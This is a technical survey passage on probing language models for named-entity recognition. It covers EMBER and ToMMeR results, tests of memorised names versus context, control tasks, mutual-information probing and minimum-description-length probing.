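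The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because some have the same number of heads but very different sizes. When the number of heads was the same, extra parameters made almost no difference to EMBER's scores on CoNLL-2003. EMBER scored 81.7 with the 410-million-parameter model and 82.3 with the 1.4-billion one, which both have 384 heads. It scored 84.6 with the 2.8-billion model and 83.9 with the 6.9-billion one, which both have 1,024.

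Part of the benefit of more heads may come from the probe rather than from better representations of names. Every extra head gives the span probe another number to work with, just as a longer hidden state does for the typing probe. The pattern also weakens with newer models. Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, has 672 heads, little more than half as many as GPT-2 XL, yet EMBER scored slightly higher with it than with GPT-2 XL on CoNLL-2003, at 86.0.

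Mention detection scores were lower than typing scores on every corpus tested. On BC5CDR, a biomedical corpus of chemicals and diseases, GPT-2 XL scored 98.9 on typing with correct boundaries and 75.5 on mention detection. On WNUT2017, a corpus of new and emerging entities, the scores were 61.1 and 39.8. Typing scores may therefore not be as high outside news and other edited text.

### When the model writes the text

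Popovič and Färber also tested EMBER on GPT-2 XL's own output. They used 50 CoNLL-2003 passages as prompts, let the model continue each one for 100 tokens, and labelled the results by hand. The prompts contained 91 names, and the continuations contained 297.

Recall fell from 79% on the prompts to 65% on the generated continuations, while precision rose slightly. The drop in recall came entirely from the span probe, which missed many more names in the continuations. When given correct boundaries, the typing probe scored 88 on both kinds of text.

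Popovič and Färber first suspected the longer texts were diluting the attention weights. They masked the weights between tokens more than ten positions apart, but most of the drop remained, so they rejected this explanation. They then trained a new span probe on generated text labelled by another NER system. Recall on the continuations rose from 193 names to 214, or 72%. On the prompts it fell from 72 names to 67, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new probe did about equally well on both kinds of text, but its overall F1 of 78 was below the 81 that the original probe reached on the prompts.

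They conclude that attention weights behave differently when a model processes text it generated. That text may also be harder to tag, since a separate NER system scored two F1 points lower on it. Either way, the categories the typing probe learned from human writing carried over to generated text, but the boundary patterns in the attention weights carried over much less well.

### ToMMeR: finding mentions from hidden states

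*ToMMeR*, an October 2025 paper by Morand, Tomeh, Mothe and Piwowarski, tests whether the hidden states also contain the boundaries. The probe, itself called ToMMeR, ignores categories and scores every span of up to 25 tokens as a mention or not. It starts from a matching score for each pair of tokens:

$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q h_i,\; W_K h_j)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, and the cosine is high when the two resulting vectors point in similar directions. Training raises the score for tokens in the same name, such as "New" and "Festival", and lowers it for tokens that don't belong together. The probe also computes a weighted sum of the entries in each token's hidden state, which gives one number per token.

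ToMMeR computes the probability that a span is a mention from a weighted sum of five values: the match between the first and last tokens, the highest and lowest matches between the last token and the other tokens after the first, and the single numbers for the last token and the token after it. At layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe has about 274,000 parameters (an appendix gives 264,198), nearly all in the two tables.

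The training labels came from GPT-3.5, which had marked entities in 45,889 passages from a large public collection of text. Morand's team used only the labels for where each entity began and ended. GPT-3.5 had left out names nested inside other names, so after a first round of training, the team added the probe's most confident predictions to the labels and trained it again.

Without further training, ToMMeR found 92.6% of the mentions in 13 NER corpora taken together. Over half of all the mentions come from two automatically labelled corpora, drawn mostly from Wikipedia. Average recall across the 13 corpora was lower, at 88.2%. Recall was 94.8% on CoNLL-2003 and 73.0% on OntoNotes.

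Precision against the same labels was only 23.2%. This was unavoidably low because each corpus has labels only for its own categories. In one that covers only diseases, every person or hospital that ToMMeR found counted as an error. But high recall means little without some other check, because a probe that marked every possible span would have a recall of 100%.

The team therefore used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge a sample of 10,000 proposed spans. A span counted as correct if it fitted Wikipedia's definition of an entity, which covers abstractions, numbers and fictional beings as well as people and places. For example, "second husband" counted as an entity. By this standard, ToMMeR's precision was about 92%.

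Five team members and colleagues checked 1,800 of the judgements. They agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.5% of the spans from a general corpus and 78.5% of those from GENIA, a corpus of biomedical abstracts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 for the general corpus and 0.24 for GENIA. Kappa is low partly because most of the answers were "yes", which makes chance agreement high. Two judges who each say "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of spans. The human judges accepted about three percentage points fewer spans than GPT-4.1-mini did, so its leniency does not explain the high precision, though the breadth of the definition might.

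The paper's headline figures are 93% recall and 92% precision, but they come from different answer keys. Against the spans that GPT-4.1-mini had approved, ToMMeR's recall was 71% on the general corpus and 68% on GENIA. Even these figures may be too high, because a version of ToMMeR proposed all the approved spans, so the answer key left out any entity that this version missed.

Of the 13 corpora, ToMMeR did worst on ACE 2005, where its recall was 42.0%. The errors showed that ACE annotators often include the article, as in "the president", while ToMMeR had learned to mark only "president". An exact-match score counts this as a miss. ACE also labels pronouns as mentions, which may account for some of the other misses.

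### Do different models share a notion of "entity"?

*ToMMeR* trains a probe for each of 19 models, which have between 14 million and 15 billion parameters, and measures how much the probes' predicted mentions overlap. The measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of mentions two sets share divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. Probes on left-to-right models scored above 75% against one another, excluding those on the smallest Pythia models. Probes on encoders such as BERT scored about ten points lower against them. The paper takes this agreement as evidence that a common notion of an entity emerges from language modelling, and describes the probes as having "no shared supervision".

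However, the probes all learned from the same GPT-3.5 labels. Two probes that imitate the same labels will tend to agree whatever the underlying models represent, as long as each model provides enough information about the words and their neighbours to distinguish the labelled spans from the rest. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the models already represented these entity concepts before the probes were trained.

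The ACE result also points to the labels. Annotators choose whether a mention includes "the", and ToMMeR followed the rule in its training data. The same hidden states can support other rules. With an added category classifier and training on OntoNotes, the system based on Llama-3.2-1B reached an F1 of 80.4 for full NER on that dataset, although the original probe had found only 73% of its mentions. If Llama's states contained one fixed notion of a mention, learning OntoNotes' version should have been harder.

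A fairer test would train two probes on each of several models, one with GPT-3.5's labels and one with ACE's. If probes on different models with the same labels agreed closely, but probes on the same model with different labels did not, the agreement would come from the labels. The opposite pattern would be evidence that the models have their own notion of an entity.

Two controls from the 2019 work would also help: a probe on word vectors without context and a probe on a network with random weights. The paper reports neither, and its results by layer make them more important. On Llama-3.2-1B, ToMMeR performed almost as well at the first layer as at any other, and clearly worse only at the last. Morand's team infers that the model computes mention boundaries very early. But after one layer, a hidden state still mostly holds information about the token itself and what the first round of attention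 added, so capital letters, common name fragments and the next word might be enough to find most boundaries.

The experiment establishes that a very small probe can decode mention boundaries from many kinds of language model. It also suggests that such a probe works better on hidden states than on attention weights. A version that used a weighted sum of attention scores had similar recall, but its precision on the judged spans was only 44%. Its size, about 2,300 parameters, may partly explain the low precision.

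### Which layers and modules to probe

Edge probing, EMBER and ToMMeR differ in their results about depth because they measure different things. ToMMeR can decode entity boundaries at the first layer, but categories need more layers. For EMBER, Popovič and Färber chose the best typing layer for each of seven models on each of two corpora, and in 12 of the 14 cases it lay between half and three-quarters of the way through the model. The exceptions were GPT-J on CoNLL-2003, at layer 12 of 28, and the smallest GPT-2 on OntoNotes, at its last layer.

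More recent work shows that it also matters which vector within a layer is probed. Each layer computes several vectors for every token. It rescales the incoming vector, applies attention, rescales again, passes the result through a small feedforward network, and adds what it has computed to the vector it received. Most studies probe only the final sum. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on these vectors in language and vision models.

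Choosing the best combination of layer and module improved accuracy much more than choosing the best layer alone. For language models, the recommended choice is the vector just after the second rescaling, 60% of the way through the network. On average, this fixed choice gave 86% of the improvement over the last layer's output that a full search achieved. For example, if the last layer gave an accuracy of 80% and the best location 85%, the fixed choice would give about 84.3%. For vision models, the best fixed choice was the activations inside the last layer's feedforward network, which gave only 42% of the improvement from a full search.

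A low score at one layer is weak evidence that the layer lacks a category, because another vector in the same layer might have scored higher. The 60% depth also fits EMBER's results for typing. But Odonnat and colleagues classified whole texts by averaging all their token vectors, which would blur the difference between a person and a place named in the same sentence. For names, a researcher still needs to search the layers and modules on validation data, separately for boundaries and categories.

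## Does the probe detect the category, or only familiar names and spelling?

A system can correctly label most names in a standard test set using the names themselves and little context. An overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe has found a general category. Better evidence comes from testing the probe on names missing from its training data and on names whose usual category is wrong in the given sentence.

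Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible cues with the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". A system could label the name "person" because Nicholas is a common first name, because "-ov" is a typical ending for Slavic surnames, or because only a person can abdicate. If the name were unfamiliar, only the verb would still indicate a person.

| Cue | Example | How to test for it |
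|---|---|---|
| The same name in training and test data | "Germany" is a location in both | Score unseen names separately |
| Capital letters | "Baghdad" in mid-sentence | Convert the text to lower case |
| Typical parts of names | "Nicholas", "-ov", "Inc." | Swap in names of the same category that lack them, or mask the name |
| Splitting into tokens | "Tobey" becomes "To" and "bey" | Compare names that split differently |
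| Stock phrases around the name | "France 0 Italy 1" in a sports report | Mask the context |

A name can be familiar from the probe's labelled data or from the language model's training text. Testing the probe on names missing from its labelled data removes only the first kind of familiarity. For example, "Mary" might not appear in the labelled data, but any large language model has processed it many times during training.

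A probe that relies on familiar names could still be detecting a concept, because the hidden states of different people's names may share something beyond spelling, even if the model learned about each name separately.

Most of the relevant experiments are now of historical interest because they used BERT, GPT-2 and other models from before 2025. Many also trained the model's own weights on the task (fine-tuning), whereas probing leaves them unchanged.

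### Names that appear in both training and test data

Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, sorted test mentions by how closely they matched names in the training data. In CoNLL-2003, 52% had appeared there in exactly the same form and with the same category. Another 20% shared a word with a training name of the same category, and 28% were new. Exact matches made up 82% of location mentions but only 14% of person mentions. A probe that had only memorized the training names could therefore recognize most locations but few people.

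Not all datasets have this much overlap. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) reports that 621 of the 862 names in the test set of MUC-7, the successor to MUC-6, were unseen.

The simplest system Taillé and colleagues tested is close to a linear probe but adds a step that picks the most plausible sequence of tags. The table shows its F1 on CoNLL-2003.

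| Vectors | Exact repeats | Partly new names | New names | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 92.2 | 80.5 | 68.6 | 83.4 |
| ELMo, with context | 93.7 | 87.2 | 80.1 | 88.7 |
| BERT-large | 93.2 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 86.2 |

Context raised ELMo's score by 1.5 points on exact repeats and by 11.5 on new names. A probe that only matched names against a list would not show that pattern. Even without context, the system scored 68.6 on new names, probably in part because ELMo builds its word vectors from characters and can therefore use spelling. When Taillé and colleagues trained the system with full ELMo on CoNLL-2003 and tested it on the social-media posts of WNUT2017, its F1 on new names was only 37.5.

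Misleading names are harder to classify than new ones. In *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) sorted the CoNLL-2003 test names by the labels each had in the training data. Their system, a recurrent network trained on the language model's vectors, was more powerful than a probe. With BERT, it scored 97.7 on names that had always had the same label, 92.4 on unseen names, and 77.8 on names that had appeared only with a different label. With GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, the scores were 98.4, 87.2 and 57.8.

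Some of the drop on misleading names comes from mistakes in the dataset's labels. When a name has one label in the training set and another in the test set, an annotator may have mislabeled one of them. Fu and colleagues used such conflicts to find errors, and corrected 65 sentences in the test set and 14 in the training set. After they retrained their best system on the corrected data, its overall F1 rose from 93.0 to 93.8.

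### How one score can hide a failure

In an example with invented numbers, two probes label the same 1,000 names, with the boundaries supplied. Of these names, 700 appeared in training with the same category and 250 did not appear at all. The other 50 appeared only with a different category, such as a "Washington" that was always a place in training but is a person here.

| Type of name | Number | Probe A correct | Probe B correct |
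|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, same category | 700 | 679 (97%) | 658 (94%) |
| Unseen | 250 | 225 (90%) | 215 (86%) |
| Ambiguous | 50 | 10 (20%) | 41 (82%) |
| All | 1,000 | 914 (91.4%) | 914 (91.4%) |

Because each probe gives every name exactly one category, each error lowers precision and recall equally, and F1 equals the share of names labelled correctly. Both probes therefore have an overall F1 of 91.4. But on ambiguous names, probe A does worse than random guessing among four categories, which would get about 25% right. Probe A mostly gives a name the category that name had in training, while probe B usually chooses the category that fits the context.

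Probe A is the better choice for labeling ordinary news stories in which unseen names are common and ambiguous ones are rare. Probe B gives much better evidence that the model represents "person" separately from particular names. The overall score can't distinguish the two probes, because failing on every ambiguous name would lower it by only five points.

With fifty names, the margin of error on the 82% is about 11 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 82% from 20% but too large to detect small differences. A purpose-built set, such as the one Ghaddar and colleagues collected, would be better.

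### The name alone and the context alone

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well a system can recognize entities from the word alone and from its context alone. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on complete sentences and another on single words. To test context alone, they ran the first copy on each test sentence repeatedly, each time replacing a different word with a token that the model had never used. The table gives token-level F1. The Wikipedia scores come from systems trained on CoNLL-2003.

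| Test set | Name and context | Name alone | Context alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 |
| Wikipedia | 75.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| MUC-6 | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 |

The name was a better source of evidence than its context in all three datasets, and its lead was largest on CoNLL-2003, where 65% of the name tokens in the test set also occur in the training set. Context did almost as well on MUC-6, partly because 35% of the people in its test set have a title such as "Mr." before their names. Titles are also a shallow cue, and so are sports scores, which contain 32% of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set. A system can label these organisations from context by learning that a word between two numbers is a team.

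Two flaws skewed the context-only scores in opposite directions. BERT had not been trained with the token that hid the words, which probably lowered its scores. But hiding one word at a time left the rest of a longer name visible. When "of" was hidden in "Gulf of Mexico", for example, the system could still use "Gulf" and "Mexico", so part of its success came from the name rather than the context.

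The human study by Agarwal and colleagues showed that people also find context insufficient. Three annotators used context to categorise 200 hidden words that an older context-only system had labelled wrongly. A majority chose the correct category for 47 words (23.5%) and a wrong one for 55.5%, with no majority for the remaining 21%. When shown only the word, annotators were right about 132 of the same 200. The comparison favours names because one system had already failed on these words using context, but it shows that relying on names is often sensible.

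With the word hidden, BERT correctly labelled about half of the cases that the annotators had failed to identify. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from similar contexts in the training data. If so, its success reflects the writing habits of Reuters journalists at least as much as a general concept of people and places.

### Replacing names with others of the same category

If a model has a general category, its output should often stay the same when one person's name replaces another's. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) tested this on NER in *Entity-Switched Datasets*. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same name, scored the result, and repeated this for 20 typical names from each of 15 populous countries.

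Fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 98.2 for people on the original text. This rose to 99.1 when the researchers substituted common American names, and fell to 93.8 with Nigerian names and 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. Precision hardly changed, so nearly all the loss came from names that BERT missed. When the researchers replaced places and organisations as well, BERT's F1 for all categories fell from 94.4 on the original text to 88.2 with Vietnamese names. The F1 of an older system based on GloVe fell from 91.2 to 73.6. That system labelled "Tien Phong" a person even right after the words "the Italian newspaper".

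These results show that names matter a great deal, but BERT still found most of the unfamiliar ones. A system that relied on a list of names would have done far worse. BERT didn't rely on capital letters either, because the version in this test converts all text to lower case. The researchers chose that version because it did better than the one that keeps capitals.

In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to tasks other than NER. They fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, correct grammar, answer questions and identify which expressions refer to the same person (coreference). For most tasks, they tried 50 random replacements for a name in each test item and recorded the best and worst results.

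In paraphrase detection, replacing company names lowered F1 from 84.8 to 79.9 in the worst case and raised it to 90.0 in the best. Replacing "Facebook" with "Microsoft" reversed one answer. In coreference, F1 ranged from 60.9 to 87.9, and only 13% of documents kept the same output under every replacement. In question answering, F1 barely changed, from 82.0 to 81.9, but Balasubramanian and colleagues tried only ten replacements there.

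Neither how common the names were nor how they split into tokens had a clear overall effect. "Goldman" appeared in only four sentence pairs in the paraphrase training data but gave better results than "Microsoft", which appeared in more than 30. There were isolated problems with tokens, however. The grammar corrector deleted a name whose first token was "In", perhaps because it treated the token as a preposition.

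*A Primer in BERTology*, a 2020 survey of research on BERT, took this kind of sensitivity as a sign that BERT forms no general idea of named entities, despite its high NER probing scores. That conclusion goes too far. Choosing the best and worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the effect of a typical replacement. If each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing a document's output, only 13% of documents would keep the same output through all 50, which is the figure for coreference. A model can also represent "person" and still use other information about a particular name, such as the gender or nationality it suggests. The experiments do show that the fine-tuned models didn't treat names within a category as interchangeable. A probe on the hidden states before and after each replacement could have tested separately whether the category was decodable.

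### GPT-2 and unfamiliar words

The BERT experiments can't separate names new to the fine-tuned system from names new to the language model. In *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, Epure and Hennequin (2022) tried to separate the two with a medium-sized GPT-2. Despite the title, they prompted the model instead of training a probe.

In the typing test, Epure and Hennequin gave GPT-2 a name without any context. They compared the probabilities it assigned to sentences such as "Anne is a person" and "Anne is a location", and took the more probable one as its answer. They had no access to GPT-2's training text, so they estimated which words were familiar to the model by measuring how confidently it could complete each word given the first tokens.

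On CoNLL-2003 names, the average F1 was 81 when the words were familiar to GPT-2 and 62 when they weren't. For locations, it fell from 74 to 37, though the unfamiliar group contained only 80 names. On a much larger collection of names from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the scores were 78 and 58. When Epure and Hennequin instead sorted those names by whether GPT-2 gave their word sequence a high probability, the scores were closer, at 77 and 70. GPT-2 could therefore often classify a new combination of familiar words, but did much worse when the words themselves were unfamiliar.

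Epure and Hennequin then tested names in context, using text from WNUT2017 and a prompt with 16 example sentences. GPT-2 had to copy out a name of the requested category, or answer "none". For people, F1 was 68 on the original sentences. Replacing the original names with familiar ones such as "Mary" raised it to 81, while replacing them with random strings such as "kiooaiql" lowered it to 63. Random strings lowered F1 more for corporations, from 66 to 51. They conclude that GPT-2 relied more on names than on context.

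The gain from familiar names supports that conclusion. The scores on random strings are harder to interpret. GPT-2's F1 on people was 63, nearly as high as with the original names. It may have used the context effectively, but it could also have scored well by copying out the strangest word, without working out whether that word named a person or a product. A meaningless string stands out in an English sentence, and about two thirds of the test sentences contained a name of the requested category. For groups, such as bands and sports teams, F1 rose from 57 to 65 with random strings.

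### Replacing the labels instead of the names

A language model may also have memorised pairs of names and labels from NER datasets on the web. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) tested this in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* by changing the labels. They gave GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, ten labelled sentences in its prompt. Its F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 58 with the usual labels, 40 with arbitrary numbers as labels, and 20 when they shuffled the usual labels among the categories. GPT-NeoX had evidently learned what the usual labels mean, but it could also sort names into categories when the labels were arbitrary numbers.

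Zhan, Wang and Huang (January 2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, studied this question in eight newer open models with three to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model to copy a sentence and put labelled tags around the names. They then repeated the training with the letters A to D in place of the four CoNLL-2003 labels, once with an explanation of each letter and once without.

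The change made almost no difference. On average, F1 changed by −0.17 points with the explanations and +0.01 without them, from about 93. On CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of the corpus, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. CleanCoNLL is a useful check because users have to assemble it from the original text and a set of corrections, so the finished version is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Zhan and colleagues also prompted the models with five examples and no fine-tuning. The scores were far lower, which they take as further evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answers.

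They conclude that the models recognise entities and don't rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the models don't need the original label words. Each letter always stood for the same category, and the models had 14,041 training sentences to learn the new code from. A model that knew "Clinton" only as an item on a list of people could learn to write B for everything on that list. By contrast, GPT-NeoX had only ten sentences to learn from and lost 18 points, which fits this explanation.

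The names stayed the same, so the experiment couldn't show how much the models depended on them. One error suggests that they did depend on them. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, but the answer key has "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier knowledge of the Permian region in Texas. Wrong categories made up 38% of that model's errors.

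A result about fine-tuned generation also doesn't settle what a probe detects. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B in this way trained 671 million parameters, while a linear probe with nine tags on the same model has about 37,000. The training could have created or strengthened the distinctions that a probe is supposed to find in the original hidden states. The fine-tuned model also has the whole sentence in its prompt before it writes the tagged copy, so it can use words that come after a name, which a probe at the name in an ordinary left-to-right pass can't do.

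To find out what a probe detects, a researcher has to change the text. Renaming the labels wouldn't help, because a label in a linear probe is only the number of a row in the table of weights, and calling row 2 "B" instead of "person" leaves every prediction unchanged. One way is to train the probe on frozen hidden states from ordinary sentences, then test it on unseen and misleading names in sentences where the words that determine the category come before the name, such as "My name is Madrid". The probe's prediction from the hidden states at "Madrid" would show whether it relies on the sentence or on the name's association with the city.

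## Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe that labels "Madrid" as a person in "My name is Madrid" must be using the rest of the sentence, but it may have learned to do so from its own labelled examples. The hidden state at "Madrid" might encode the word and the words before it separately, without encoding that Madrid is a person. A flexible probe could then learn to label a city's name as a person when it follows "my name is", so the category would come from the probe rather than the language model.

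Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if hidden states preserve all the information in a text, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. They describe a possible example from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe with a hidden layer often labelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, although the annotators had marked them as singular. They suspect that the probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them. A linear probe made this mistake much less often.

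*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to a chosen account of how a task is done.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that the language model cannot have prepared for. For part of speech, they built it in four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
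2. Draw a random tag for each word from the 45 real tags, so that common tags come up more often.
3. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the new tags, and score it on test sentences.

This is a control task. The tags follow no pattern, so the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity compares the two scores:

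$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows results for four probes on the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
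| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy on those tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights did, if Hewitt and Liang chose the settings well.

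Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), because random tags were harder to memorise from the second layer. They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, and that the probe uses this to predict the part of speech. The first layer's small lead in accuracy might then have little to do with how well each layer represents parts of speech. This alternative explanation doesn't establish that the second layer is better.

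### A control task for names

For entity typing with known boundaries, a researcher could give each distinct name a random category and keep it in every sentence:

| Name | Real category | Random category |
|---|---|---|
| Ekeus | Person | Location |
| Baghdad | Location | Organisation |
| U.N. | Organisation | Organisation |
| Washington | Depends on the sentence | Person |

Names of more than one word are hard to label at random in a control task. If each word gets its own random category, "New" may become a person and "York" an organisation, which leaves no whole name to score. If each full name gets one, "Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" receive unrelated labels, although the hidden states at their last word may be very similar. Aduah and Meyer built a control task for part of speech in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but saw no obvious way to extend it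 to names.

One study compared NER probes on seven trained models with probes on randomly re-initialised copies of the same models. The probes on the trained models did better at every layer in all six languages. On Luganda names, two models with no Luganda in their training data improved on their random copies by more than a model trained on Luganda did. All the probes had the same design and the same labelled data, so the differences between models must come from the hidden states.

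Rare names also make the control score harder to interpret. A probe can't memorise a random label for a name missing from its training data, so the share of test names it has seen limits its control score. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) estimate that a program could correctly label 98% of the part-of-speech test items in OntoNotes by remembering training examples, but only 71% of the names.

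Suppose a probe has memorised every name in its training data, and 70% of the test names are among them. For the rest, it guesses the most common category and is right 16% of the time, so its control score is about 75%. If it scores 95% on the real task, its selectivity is 20 points, which looks respectable even though the probe memorised everything it could. For parts of speech, where 98% of the test items appear in the training data, the same memorisation would give a selectivity near zero.

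Scoring both tasks only on names from the training data would remove this distortion, but it would also exclude the unseen names, which provide better evidence of a general category. Researchers probably need to report scores both with and without the unseen names.

A probe would score well on a control task for full NER by labelling every token O, just as it does on the real data when measured by token accuracy. A single unlucky random draw could also label every "the" in the corpus as a person.

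### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label *T* and a hidden state *R*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the hidden state, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, can't fall below it except through sampling error. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information in the hidden state, and the best available probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the hidden state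 encoding the property, so researchers have no reason to restrict the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues add that control tasks penalise memorisation, although memory is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with a default guess for unfamiliar words. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving each word only one label. "Love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and "Washington" would have the same label whether it referred to a person or a place.

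They point out that their own argument has the awkward implication that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors must then contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure how well English sentences predict the labels.

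The experiments tested grammar rather than names, in 11 languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits fell to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the word alone, so the other six results must reflect the limits of the probes and their training data. Even these estimates of information therefore depended on how easily a probe could extract it.

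Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, yet only the plain text is any use to a reader without the key. They measure usable information instead, which depends on a chosen set of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones:

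$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

This is the lowest average loss that any probe in the set can approach. Choosing the set amounts to a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

Using simple probes then needs a different justification. A reasonable one for linear probes is that attention and feedforward networks begin by taking weighted sums of the vectors they receive, so information that a linear probe can extract is in a form that the next layer can easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show this, and call for a more rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Their argument refutes the claim that simple probes measure the amount of information better, but not this reason for using them.

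### Control scores also depend on the model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a flaw in the reasoning behind control tasks. Their prompt was a trained prefix, a series of vectors that GPT-2 processes along with the text, rather than a question in words. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed and took the label from its next-token prediction. The table gives the accuracy they reported on part-of-speech tags and on a control task.

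| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

In the last two columns, all three methods memorised far more from the trained model, which apparently makes individual words easier to tell apart. A control task therefore measures more than the probe's ability to memorise. Researchers can still use selectivity to compare different probes on the same hidden states, but a comparison between models or layers mixes the probe's capacity with how clearly the vectors identify each word.

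Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the two ELMo layers already relied on such a difference, so the finding doesn't undermine it. The finding does undermine the claim that only the probe can learn a control task.

On OntoNotes names, the prefix reached 93.8% with the trained GPT-2 and the linear probe reached 87.8%. With random weights, the prefix scored 15.9%, no better than always choosing the most common category, while the linear probe scored 29.8%. Li and colleagues infer that the prefix learns little by itself. That inference is too generous, because the same method memorised enough random tags to score 74.5% on the trained model. A prefix works by steering GPT-2, so it may have scored poorly with random weights because the network had nothing useful to steer.

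### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's score and the effort needed to reach a good one. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She needs few bits if the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states.

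With their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

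*K* is the number of categories, *S* is the number of blocks, and $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*. The *x*s are hidden states, the *y*s are labels, and $\theta_i$ is the set of probe parameters after training on the first $t_i$ examples. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits.

This example uses 400 names in four categories and invented probabilities. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to encode, so the whole set takes 800 bits. The probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

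| Block | Probe trained on | Model A: probability and cost | Model B: probability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names 1–100 | Nothing | 0.25: 200 bits | 0.25: 200 bits |
| Names 101–200 | 100 names | 0.8: 32 bits | 0.4: 132 bits |
| Names 201–400 | 200 names | 0.9: 30 bits | 0.6: 147 bits |
| Total | | About 263 bits | About 480 bits |

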